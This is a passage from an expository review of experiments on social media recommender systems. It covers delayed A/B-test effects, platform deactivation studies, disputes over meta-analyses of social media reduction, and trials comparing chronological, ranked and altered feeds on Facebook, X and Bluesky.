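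Changes to the quality of content have produced similar reversals. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a Facebook test that removed some of the quality adjustments from a random group's ranking, including those that demoted clickbait and pages stuffed with ads. After a month, the group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, it was less active than other users. YouTube tried the opposite and demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group. If either company had judged by activity or watch time after three or four weeks, it would have chosen the version that people eventually used less.

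Such reversals seem to be uncommon. Most people at the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe weren't much worried about them, and thought published work exaggerates them because they make good stories. Netflix looked back at 200 of its tests and found that in 95% of them, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months. Microsoft searched for an experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the other direction, but found none. However, the Netflix comparison ends at two months, and the reversal in Facebook's quality test appeared somewhere between one month and two years.

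The size of an effect is less dependable than its direction. When Pinterest tested notification badges, daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain eventually shrank to 2.5%. Effects can also grow. Workshop participants said that when a social network changes its ranking, the effect on daily users can take about a month to reach half its final size. If that effect follows a curve like Google's, a two-week test captures only about 28% of it. Companies often try to predict the rest statistically from early measurements, but they need at least a few long tests to check those predictions.

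### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

The users changed in all these experiments, but the recommender also changed in the field experiment mentioned earlier from *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, by Shilei Luo, Song Yao and Dennis Zhang. The temporary campaign ran on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. The platform had 28 celebrities record clips of under 30 seconds telling viewers that it was late and they should go to bed.

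For about a week in spring 2022, the platform gave these clips a small bonus in the ranking for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The bonus applied only between 1 and 5 a.m. and stopped once a user had been shown one clip. Everyone else had the normal ranking. Luo, Yao and Zhang followed 100,000 people from each group.

People in the campaign group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18% more time overall. These averages cover the whole group, but only 18.48% of its members saw a reminder, compared with 2.26% of the control group. If the reminders caused the entire difference, late-night use rose by about 93% among people who saw one because of the campaign.

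The increase outlasted the campaign, as the researchers' weekly figures show.

| Week | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 week later | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 2 weeks later | +6.1% | +0.8% |
| 4 weeks later | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 6 weeks later | +4.8% | +0.9% |
| 8 weeks later | +3.6% | No clear difference |

The late-night increase is statistically significant throughout. The evidence on total use is weaker. In three of the first six weeks after the campaign, the difference is significant only by a lenient test, and after that it can't be distinguished from zero.

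Luo, Yao and Zhang think the recommender had been underestimating how much some users liked celebrity videos. It had seldom shown them any, so it had little data on their interest. The campaign showed these users a celebrity, they watched, and the recommender adjusted their feeds. The researchers call this forced exploration. It would explain why people's feeds shifted toward games, anime and sports, which were popular with fans of celebrity videos, and away from news, books and cars. The more often a kind of video had appeared alongside celebrity content in such fans' feeds before the campaign, the more its share tended to grow.

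The results don't fit well with the simpler explanation that people responded to the novelty of a film star telling them to go to bed. The appeal of a novelty should wear off, and it should mostly affect viewing of the reminders themselves, but this effect lasted eight weeks after the bonus ended and changed the mix across 38 categories. Time spent on live broadcasts, which come from outside the short-video feed, didn't change. That is also evidence against the celebrities having made people fonder of the app as a whole, though the researchers can't fully exclude this.

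They also tested whether the changes were largest among people whose feeds had contained a moderate amount of celebrity content, where the recommender had the most to learn. The estimated changes were largest in that group, but the differences between groups are too small to be statistically reliable.

The change in the mix of recommended videos seems too small to have raised late-night use by 14.75%. Games went from 3.92% of recommendations to about 4.07%, and the other shifts were mostly smaller. Luo, Yao and Zhang suggest that the recommender also got better at choosing videos within each category, and people did become slightly more likely to watch what it offered. There is good evidence that novelty alone didn't cause the increase, but it is less certain how much came from the recommender's learning.

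The campaign may have worked as intended on a few people. Among those who hadn't used the app between 1 and 5 a.m. in the week before, late-night use was slightly lower in the campaign group, though the difference was only marginally significant.

A one-week test would have revealed that the campaign was backfiring, but it would have overstated the lasting increase in late-night use and couldn't have shown that the effect would outlast the campaign.

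The experiment also shows why Google's method is difficult to apply to feeds. If a difference remained after both groups were given the same page, Google could attribute it to a change in the users. On a personalized platform, restoring the same ranking rules doesn't restore the same feed, because the recommender has learned different things about the two groups. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) studied how members' behaviour changed over time when they were shown different ads in their feeds. In any such feed, a lasting difference could come from the members, the software or both.

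### Wellbeing

These experiments show that people's behaviour can take months to respond to a change, but they mostly measured only how much people used the service. If the extra late-night viewing made people sleep less, the sleep-reminder data wouldn't show it, because nobody asked people how they slept.

In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to evaluate ranking changes meant to encourage "meaningful social interactions". Cunningham and colleagues report that the survey found no difference in general wellbeing between people with the new ranking and a group that had gone without the changes for six months. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but did not affect general wellbeing. Platform staff and academics at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop said that ranking changes typically move measures such as wellbeing and polarization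 by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months.

Those results are evidence against large average effects from these changes. If Facebook's 100,000 respondents were split evenly, the survey had a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.018 SD. But a loss of 0.3 SD among 5% of users would lower the average by only 0.015 SD, which the survey could easily have missed. Both groups were still using Facebook, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of Facebook itself.

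Researchers can study welfare over longer periods without starting a new experiment. Facebook already keeps a holdout group to measure the combined effect of the changes it tests. Researchers used this group to study how advertising affected users' welfare over nine years, as Collis describes in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. They could use the same approach to ask people about sleep or mood, if the company allowed it.

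### Which results become public

The published experiments are a poor guide to how common delayed effects are. Companies choose which tests to extend, and Sigerson and colleagues note that teams usually end a test early if its effect is very large in either direction. Tests of obviously bad changes therefore seldom run long enough to show their long-term effects.

Companies also influence what researchers can say. Goli and colleagues disclose that Pandora let them present their scientific results as long as they didn't discuss what the company should do in response. Registering a trial in advance can make it harder to hide or alter a result, but Reiley registered the Pandora experiment two years after it ended (*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Advertising*, 2018).

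Google and Meta both reported that treating users better, through changes to ads and notifications respectively, was also good for the company. A company has much less reason to publish a test in which annoying people kept them on the app for years. Some of the less flattering evidence, including the Facebook test that removed quality adjustments, comes from internal documents. Meta also did not publish its study of what happened when people stopped using its platforms, and the study later came out in litigation.

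## Experiments that reduce people's use of a platform

Outside researchers have published several experiments like Project Mercury, the study that Meta left unpublished. The researchers pay randomly chosen people to stop using a platform for a few weeks, then compare how they feel with a control group. These deactivation experiments measure wellbeing directly, unlike most company tests. But people who leave Facebook also lose its news, advertisements and contact with friends, so the results measure the effect of the whole platform, not just the ranking.

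### How a deactivation experiment works

The largest of these experiments ran before the 2020 US presidential election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes a partnership between Meta's researchers and unpaid academics. The academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta couldn't block publication.

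Meta put invitations at the top of the feeds of 10.6 million Facebook users and 2.6 million Instagram users. Before assigning anyone to a group, the researchers asked people who clicked how much money they would want per week to deactivate their accounts, and kept those who would accept $25. Otherwise, the people most attached to Facebook would have dropped out of only the deactivation group, and the two groups would not have been comparable.

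A random 27% of participants were then offered $150 to stay off for six weeks. The control group got $25 for staying off for only the first week. Both groups therefore deactivated, and the experiment measures the effect of five extra weeks. Meta used its own records to check who came back. During those five weeks, about 90% of the control group used the platform on a given day, compared with 15 to 20% of the deactivation group. After the election, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

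Since some people in the deactivation group logged back in, a simple comparison of the groups understates the effect of staying off. The researchers corrected for this with a standard method that amounts to

effect of staying off = difference in emotional state ÷ difference in use

The difference in use would be 1 if everyone in the deactivation group had stayed off completely. For Facebook it was 0.87. Dividing the gap of about 0.052 SD between the groups by 0.87 gives an estimated effect of 0.060 SD on people who stayed off because of the payment.

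### Effects on mood, news knowledge and later use

In an earlier experiment, run in the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) found that people who left Facebook knew less about the news but spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*). Their wellbeing rose by 0.09 SD. They continued to use Facebook much less after the experiment ended, and they put a lower monetary value on it than the control group did.

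The *World Happiness Report 2026*, from Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre, notes that after a happier month without Facebook, people would still demand a significant amount of money to stay off it for another. Measuring Facebook's benefit to people by that sum would give a different answer from asking about their mood.

The 2020 study found smaller effects on mood, with far more people.

| Effect of staying off | Facebook | Instagram |
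|---|---|---|
| People who completed the final survey | 17,802 | 13,480 |
| Overall emotional state | 0.060 SD better | 0.041 SD better |
| Happiness | 0.064 SD better | 0.044 SD better |
| Depression | 0.039 SD better | 0.026 SD better |
| Anxiety | 0.028 SD better | 0.024 SD better |
| Daily time on the platform's app | 37 minutes less | 20 minutes less |
| Daily time on all phone apps | 9 minutes less | No clear change |

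Leaving Facebook produced an overall improvement of 0.060 SD, with a plausible range of about 0.03 to 0.09 SD. The effect is very unlikely to be due to chance. An improvement of that size would move someone from the middle of the distribution past about 2.4% of other people. Psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve wellbeing by 0.27 SD on average, so the effect of leaving Facebook was about 22% as large, and the effect of leaving Instagram about 15%.

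The evidence on Instagram is weaker. The overall effect of deactivating it is statistically significant on its own, but not after a correction for the 61 outcomes the project examined. Without a correction, about three of the 61 would look significant by chance even if deactivation did nothing. The American magazine Reason (2025) raised this objection and added that neither experiment found a clear effect on anxiety.

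Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 SD, more than twice as much as any other group defined by age and sex. On Facebook, the larger gains were among people over 35. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons, so another experiment is needed to confirm them. The effects were not detectably larger for heavy users, which is surprising if the harm grows with time spent. The effects also didn't clearly depend on how politically engaged people were, so there is no sign that election posts were responsible.

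People who cut back on Facebook spent about three quarters of the time they saved on other apps, such as YouTube, and people who cut back on Instagram spent all of it on other apps. The Instagram experiment therefore tested whether people feel better using TikTok, YouTube and a web browser instead of Instagram, and it provides little evidence about whether they would feel better if they put their phones away.

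### A bonus that reveals habits

If people go on using Facebook less after the payments stop, their earlier use may have been partly a habit. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) define addiction as a combination of habit formation and self-control problems. Habit formation means that using something today makes a person want it more later. That can be harmless, as when practising the guitar makes someone keener to play. People have a self-control problem when they use something more than they would have chosen in advance.

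About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for a combined average of 153 minutes a day. The researchers told a random quarter of participants that, three weeks later, they would start earning $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. The bonus lasted three weeks.

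| Three-week period | Change in daily use compared with controls |
|---|---|
| Bonus announced but not yet in force | −5 minutes |
| Bonus in force | −56 minutes |
| First period afterwards | −19 minutes |
| Second period afterwards | −12 minutes |

In the last two periods, participants received no payment for using their phones less, so the remaining reduction is evidence of habit formation. Habits can also form in the other direction, so a ranking that gets someone to watch more this month can raise retention next month.

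People who took full account of their habits would also start cutting down before the bonus began, because that would make the paid reduction easier. Participants' early reduction was only about 12% of what the researchers' model predicts for such people. Yet when asked to forecast their use after the bonus ended, participants predicted the lasting reduction quite accurately, so they seem to have known about the habit without acting on it.

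### Limits that reveal self-control problems

The researchers also gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily limits on their apps. Changes took effect the next day, so nobody could raise a limit in the moment, although most could get extra time after a delay. Without being paid to, 89% of those offered the tool set limits tight enough to constrain their usual use, and 78% still had such limits in the final three weeks. People who always stop when they mean to would have no use for these limits. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, and the reduction faded only slightly over 12 weeks, so novelty is an unlikely explanation. Participants were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

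The limits alone understate how much self-control problems add to use, because extra use today feeds tomorrow's habit. The bonus results allow a rough correction. After a 56-minute reduction, 19 minutes remained in the next period and 12 in the one after, which is 63% as much. If the effect kept shrinking at that rate, the later reductions would add up to

19 ÷ (1 − 0.63) ≈ 52 minutes

That is 0.92 times the original reduction. A permanent change that directly removes 22 minutes would therefore eventually reduce use by about 22 × 1.92, or 42 minutes. Allcott and colleagues' full model gives 48 minutes, or 31% of use. It assumes that the limits removed self-control problems entirely, which makes the estimate conservative, since many people gave themselves more time when they reached a limit. It also assumes that habits fade at a constant rate, which the researchers could check for only six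 weeks after the bonus.

Participants differed widely from the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos had spread across the platforms, and the participants were adults with an average age of 34. The surveys also guided participants through setting their limits, so just adding the tool to a settings menu would probably have had less effect.

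The experiment also offers some evidence on whether people foresee their own overuse, as users do in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Participants without the bonus or the limits underestimated their future use by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. But predicting how long you will spend on an app is easier than predicting whether the time will be worthwhile.

Using the apps less made people feel somewhat better. The bonus group improved by 0.09 SD on an index of wellbeing, mostly because they could concentrate better and were less distracted. Their happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety didn't clearly change. The group with limits improved by 0.04 SD, which could be chance. Both groups reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep because of their phones.

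These results mostly support the proxy explanation, because people set limits on their use straight away. The habit takes weeks to show, so the delay explanation applies to it as well.

### Blocking the internet on phones

Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) later tested a broader restriction than removing a single platform. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, they asked 467 adults to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online on a laptop. One group started immediately and another started later. In the first group, screen time fell from 314 minutes a day to 161 during the block, then rose to 265 after it ended.

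Participants' mental health, wellbeing and attention all improved. Castelo and colleagues put the effect on depression symptoms at 0.56, which they compare favourably with antidepressants. But this figure isn't on the same scale as the 0.060 SD from the Facebook experiment, because it divides the average change by the standard deviation of people's changes, which is usually smaller than the standard deviation of their scores. If scores before and after the block had a correlation of 0.8, for example, 0.56 would correspond to about 0.35 standard deviations of the scores. Antidepressant trials also normally measure how much better a drug does than a placebo, whereas 0.56 is a before-and-after change with no placebo comparison.

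Healio's *Blocking internet on mobile devices improves well-being, mental health* (2025) reports that 91% of participants improved on at least one of the three outcomes. Chance alone could produce much of this figure. If the block had no effect and three unrelated scores were each as likely to rise as to fall, 87.5% of people would still improve on at least one. The real outcomes are related, so the figure expected from chance is lower, but still high.

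According to McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*, 57% of participants installed the app and only a quarter stayed offline for the full two weeks. In an account of the trial, Ferdinand notes that those who kept the block on for at least ten days had started out with better mental health and attention than the others. So the trial gives good reason to think that a large cut in phone use helps some people, but its effect sizes are hard to compare with those of the Facebook study.

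### Why the meta-analyses disagree

In 2024 the psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 social media experiments in a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many trials and gives more weight to the more precise ones. He concluded that the average effect was no different from zero. Jonathan Haidt, who blames social media for much of the rise in youth mental illness, disputed this with his colleague Zach Rausch in After Babel's *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*. They argue that Ferguson got effect sizes and sample sizes wrong and made mistakes about which studies to include, and that the result would have been statistically significant without these errors.

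Their own statistics also drew criticism. In *A Response to Jonathan Haidt's Response*, Jané (2024) grants some of their points but thinks they misunderstand how meta-analysis works. Jané wanted to analyze anxiety and depression separately, with a model that accounts for multiple measurements from the same trial.

Part of the dispute is about how long the interventions last. *Social media reduction or abstinence interventions* (2025), a reanalysis of Ferguson's data, found that interventions of a week or longer improved mental health by 0.156 SD, and suggested that about three weeks might be ideal. If the first few days without an app are unpleasant, averaging very short trials with longer ones could hide a benefit. Jané objected that a preprint of this reanalysis repeated many of Haidt and Rausch's mistakes.

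Newer reviews haven't settled whether using social media less improves mental health. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) pooled ten studies of people who gave up social media completely. According to PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health*, the review found no significant effect on good moods, bad moods or life satisfaction, and longer breaks worked no better. Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction*, also included trials in which people only cut down. They found an improvement of 0.17 SD across 32 articles and called it weak support for restricting use. A 2026 preprint, *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, found improvements of 0.22 SD in depression and 0.36 SD in wellbeing across 35 studies, though results varied widely between trials.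 Longer interventions had larger effects on depression.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A review of ten trials can miss a modest effect that a review of 32 can detect, so the null result doesn't show that the effect is zero. The reviews also measure different outcomes. Someone's depression symptoms may ease in three weeks while their overall satisfaction with life stays the same.

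The positive averages may be too high, however. The 32 articles Burnell and colleagues reviewed cover 5,544 people, an average of about 170 per article. By the rule of thumb given earlier, a trial with 85 people per group can reliably detect only effects of about 0.43 SD or larger, and detecting 0.17 SD would take about 550 per group. A trial this small usually reaches statistical significance only if chance has exaggerated the effect. If researchers publish the significant trials and leave the others unpublished, the average will be too high.

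The 2020 study is far larger than any of these trials and found a smaller effect. Its researchers calculated that seven earlier experiments, each with at least a week of abstention, had an average effect of 0.11 SD. Publication bias or differences between the experiments could explain the gap. Many small trials restrict all social media and recruit students, while the 2020 study removed one platform from adults of all ages. Neither Burnell and colleagues' review nor the 2026 preprint can have included the 2020 study, because more people completed it than the two reviews cover combined.

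The evidence suggests that a few weeks with less social media makes people feel slightly better on average, probably by 0.05 to 0.2 standard deviations. The preprint's estimate that briefly reducing social media use worldwide could relieve 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms goes well beyond this evidence, which comes mostly from college-aged people over one to three weeks.

### Objections to the experiments

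People know when they have left Facebook, so those who expect a break to help, or who think the researchers expect it to, may report feeling better even if it doesn't. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* argues that telling a control group to carry on as usual doesn't solve this problem, so it gave its own control group an alternative activity. For the same reason, the 2020 study had its control group deactivate for a week. Allcott and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that such expectations have little influence in this setting, but concede that they can't rule it out.

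*Digital Addiction* contains a hint that knowing one's group can affect survey answers. People who knew the bonus was coming reported more signs of addiction than the control group, even though their phone use had barely changed. Perhaps they had been hoping to cut down and felt they were failing. Their answers made them look worse, so knowing one's group needn't always exaggerate the benefits.

Another objection is that quitting a platform alone is different from quitting along with one's friends. A student who quits Instagram while her friends stay may miss invitations and jokes. If they all quit, the benefit could be larger because they might arrange to meet some other way, or smaller because they might lose a useful way to keep in touch. Many young people who would want money to leave Instagram or TikTok by themselves would pay for everyone to leave. The 2020 paper acknowledges that its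 results might not hold if many users deactivated at once. *Digital Addiction* also leaves out such effects, although its researchers think that one person's overuse may draw others in and so make total overuse larger than they estimate.

The short duration of these experiments matters most for delayed effects. Five weeks off Facebook can reveal a harm that fades within five weeks of stopping. If ten years of use have ended someone's friendships or changed what they expect of their own body, a month away is unlikely to reverse that. The first weeks on a platform may also affect people differently from the tenth year, and nearly all participants in these experiments were already regular users. An index of distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 SD between 2008 and 2022. Leaving Instagram improved the mood of people that age by about 17% of that amount, but Allcott and colleagues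 warn that this doesn't show how much of the worsening Instagram caused.

The participants were also unusual. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the 2020 study, and anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to leave was excluded. The people excluded may have been the most dependent on the platform or have got the most out of it. The researchers weighted the results to match users' politics, education, activity and other traits, but couldn't adjust for differences they hadn't measured. Still, the experiment is better evidence than a comparison of light and heavy users. As with Pandora's ads, the usual non-experimental methods gave unreliable estimates, some with the wrong sign.

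### Access and ranking

Even a perfect deactivation experiment could not isolate the effect of engagement ranking, because it removes the whole platform. Suppose that keeping up with friends on Facebook improves people's mood by 0.10 SD and that the ranking worsens it by 0.16 SD. Leaving would then improve mood by 0.06 SD, close to the estimate in the 2020 study. Leaving would improve mood by the same amount if the ranking had no effect and the 0.16 SD harm came from seeing other people's holidays, which a chronological feed would also show.

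If engagement ranking does similar harm on YouTube and TikTok, people who switched to those apps escaped little of it, and the experiments would mostly miss that harm too. The time limits in *Digital Addiction* also don't isolate the effect of ranking, because they restrict a whole app regardless of what keeps people there. Its researchers wrote in 2026 that the field still needs to distinguish features that are merely engaging from those people would rather not have. To find out which kind engagement ranking is, researchers have to change the ranking while letting people keep using the platform.

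## Experiments that change the ranking while people keep using the platform

In 2020, alongside the deactivation experiment, Meta and its academic partners randomly assigned consenting users to either a chronological feed or the usual ranked one for three months around the presidential election. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) reports samples of 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. If the ranking was making people more hostile to the other party, removing it might have reduced that hostility.

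### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms, according to *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023). They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil language and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* reports that hateful and intolerant content fell by almost half.

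None of this had a detectable effect on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other. Guess and colleagues also found no changes in disagreement over issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

The mixed results on content show that replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one can remove protections as well as harms. Facebook's ranking demoted sources that repeatedly shared misinformation, and the chronological feed did not.

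The same project ran two related experiments on Facebook. In one, about 23,000 people had feeds with or without reshared posts for three months. People whose feeds had no reshared posts saw much less political news and clicked less. Their political attitudes didn't change, but they knew less about the news, because more of the reshared content came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. In the other, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues cut the posts that people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. The experiment had 23,377 users, and the change had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including affective polarization and belief in false claims.

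These null results are fairly precise. Cunningham, in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, puts the effect of each change on affective polarization at under 0.03 SD. American affective polarization has grown by about 1.1 SD over 40 years, so none of these changes would quickly undo much of it.

### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranked feed around the election to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. The experiment's control group therefore had a ranked feed that Meta had altered to show less of this news, and Guess and colleagues' paper didn't report the changes.

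Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to estimate how much difference this made. The untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% in the period from election day to early March. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

A rough calculation suggests that the emergency changes could explain only part of that gap. The experiment ran from September 24 to December 23, with a little over half of it after election day. Assuming the changes caused the whole 24% drop and affected only the ranked feed, the usual ranking would have shown about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed if the changes were in force only after election day, and 22% less if they were in force throughout. Both figures are approximate because the two studies define untrustworthy content differently.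 The effect on polarization is harder to correct for these changes, because nobody measured how Facebook's usual ranking would have affected people that autumn.

Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Neil Malhotra, one of the team, says in Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* that the findings apply only to the algorithms of fall 2020. But readers can't tell from a general caveat that the comparison feed changed partway through the experiment. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a response to two of Guess's co-authors, objects that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the measures.

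Bagchi and colleagues also worry that in future studies, a company that knows researchers are studying it could change its ranking to look better. Academics register their plans in advance, but platforms don't register changes to their algorithms, and the public still doesn't know when most of the 63 changes took effect. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) reports that the project's independent evaluator called the arrangement "independence by permission". Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, so its ranked feed may no longer offer the same protection against misinformation.

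### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Researchers can run these experiments without a company's help if users can choose their own feed. In 2023 X had one tab for its ranked feed and another for a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned tab. The experiment lasted seven weeks on average, and 4,965 people completed it. About 85% said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed.

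Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed and 24% used the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues could therefore test the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off, whereas the Meta experiment tested only switching it off.

| Outcome, in SD | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| All attitudes on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
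| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Each figure compares people who switched feeds with similar people who stayed on their original feed. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one had statistically significant effects on engagement and on all the attitudes to policy and news, while switching the other way had no significant effects. For example, 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological one. Most of the shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this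 reliably.

Sample size probably doesn't explain the difference between the effects of switching on and switching off. The switching-off comparison had three times as many participants, so its estimates are more precise. The published figures imply a plausible range of about −0.03 to 0.06 SD for its effect on the overall index of attitudes, which excludes anything close to a 0.12 SD shift back.

People's engagement wouldn't have revealed that their opinions had moved to the right. Such a move isn't in itself a harm, and some users would call it an improvement.

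### Newly followed accounts

Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm's influence persists because it changes whom people follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. News organizations supplied 27% of posts in the chronological feed but 11% in the ranked one. The ranked feed had more posts from political activists (27%, compared with 22% in the chronological feed) and more conservative posts (17%, compared with about 15%).

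People who switched to the ranked feed then followed more conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations. The share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds, which they would see if they switched back, was now 9 percentage points (60%) higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

Suppose the ranked feed introduces someone to ten activists, and she follows them all. When she returns to the chronological feed, posts from accounts she doesn't follow disappear, but the ten activists' posts remain. The ranking algorithm therefore still partly determines what she sees after she has switched it off. X's ranking formula also rewards this outcome by adding points for a predicted follow.

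This could explain why Meta's experiment found no effect on attitudes. The people it moved to a chronological feed had used the ranked one before, so they kept whatever friends, pages and groups it had led them to. Even if years of ranking had shaped their attitudes, three months without it might not have changed them. Gauthier and colleagues note that deactivating Facebook in 2018, which also removed the followed accounts, did reduce political polarization. In 2020, however, the effect of deactivation on votes for Trump did not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance.

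There are reasons to be cautious about this explanation. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than the others, and used X more for news. The contrast between switching the algorithmic feed on and switching it off remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences. But they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control, which might affect both the choice of feed and the response to it. The evidence on followed accounts also comes from a smaller group of 2,387 participants, only 556 of whom had started on the chronological feed.

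Facebook may also differ from X because many of its users connect mainly with people they know offline, which would give the ranking less influence over whose posts they see. Nobody has published a comparable test of switching Facebook's algorithm on.

The direction of the political shift may be specific to X in 2023. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm amplified whatever political content was most engaging, which at the time happened to be conservative. Celia Díaz Catalán, also quoted there, adds that nobody knows whether the effect lasts, grows or fades over longer periods.

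### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching from a ranked feed to a chronological one changes many things at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues varied exposure to only one kind of content.

Participants used X on a computer with a browser extension that sent their For You feed to the researchers' server. There, a language model checked each political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic attitude, such as partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. It flagged posts that expressed at least four, which were about a third of the political posts people saw.

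The study consisted of two experiments in the summer of 2024. One moved flagged posts far down the feed and had 727 participants, including controls. The other added more flagged posts to the feed and had 529 participants. Feeds stayed the same for the first three days, and the treatment groups saw altered feeds for the next seven.

Participants rated their feelings toward the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer flagged posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their controls, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. Both results only just reached statistical significance, with plausible effect sizes ranging from about 0.2 to more than 4 degrees. The effects went in opposite directions, as expected, which is reassuring. Their similar size is more surprising, because removing posts cut exposure by 91% while inserting them raised it by only 23%,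 but the ranges are wide enough that the similarity could be due to chance.

The experiment also changed how much anger and sadness people reported, but only when the researchers asked in the feed. People who saw fewer flagged posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale. A survey the day after the experiment asked how often people had felt such emotions over the past week and found no clear difference. The feelings may have passed quickly, or people may have remembered them poorly. This effect supports the proxy explanation because a company could have detected it with a question in the feed. A survey a week later would have been less useful.

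Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent, sessions, likes or reposts, but the experiment could easily have missed a commercially important effect. People who saw more flagged posts reposted 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in the control group, and even that difference wasn't statistically significant.

The experiment also doesn't show that engagement ranking favours flagged posts over other political posts. In the researchers' data, flagged posts drew no more engagement than moderate political ones. But political posts drew more engagement than non-political ones, so a ranker could promote hostility by promoting political posts in general.

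### Three feeds on Bluesky

On Facebook and X, researchers have to test whatever algorithm the company uses. The social network Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds, so a team led by William Brady could write its own engagement ranking. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes the team's experiment, which randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by engagement, another was chronological, and the third reduced the influence of extreme users who post a lot.

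Engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content the most, by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives 57.3% for political posts alone after the election.

People with the engagement feed came to believe that others in their network were more hostile to the opposing party. They also misjudged how much their network disapproved of toxic posts, but two accounts of the study disagree about the direction of the error. Northwestern reports that they underestimated the disapproval, while Kellogg Insight reports that they overestimated it. Kellogg Insight's version makes more sense, since both accounts describe the result as unexpected. Brady suggests that people saw toxic posts attracting angry replies and concluded that nobody approved.

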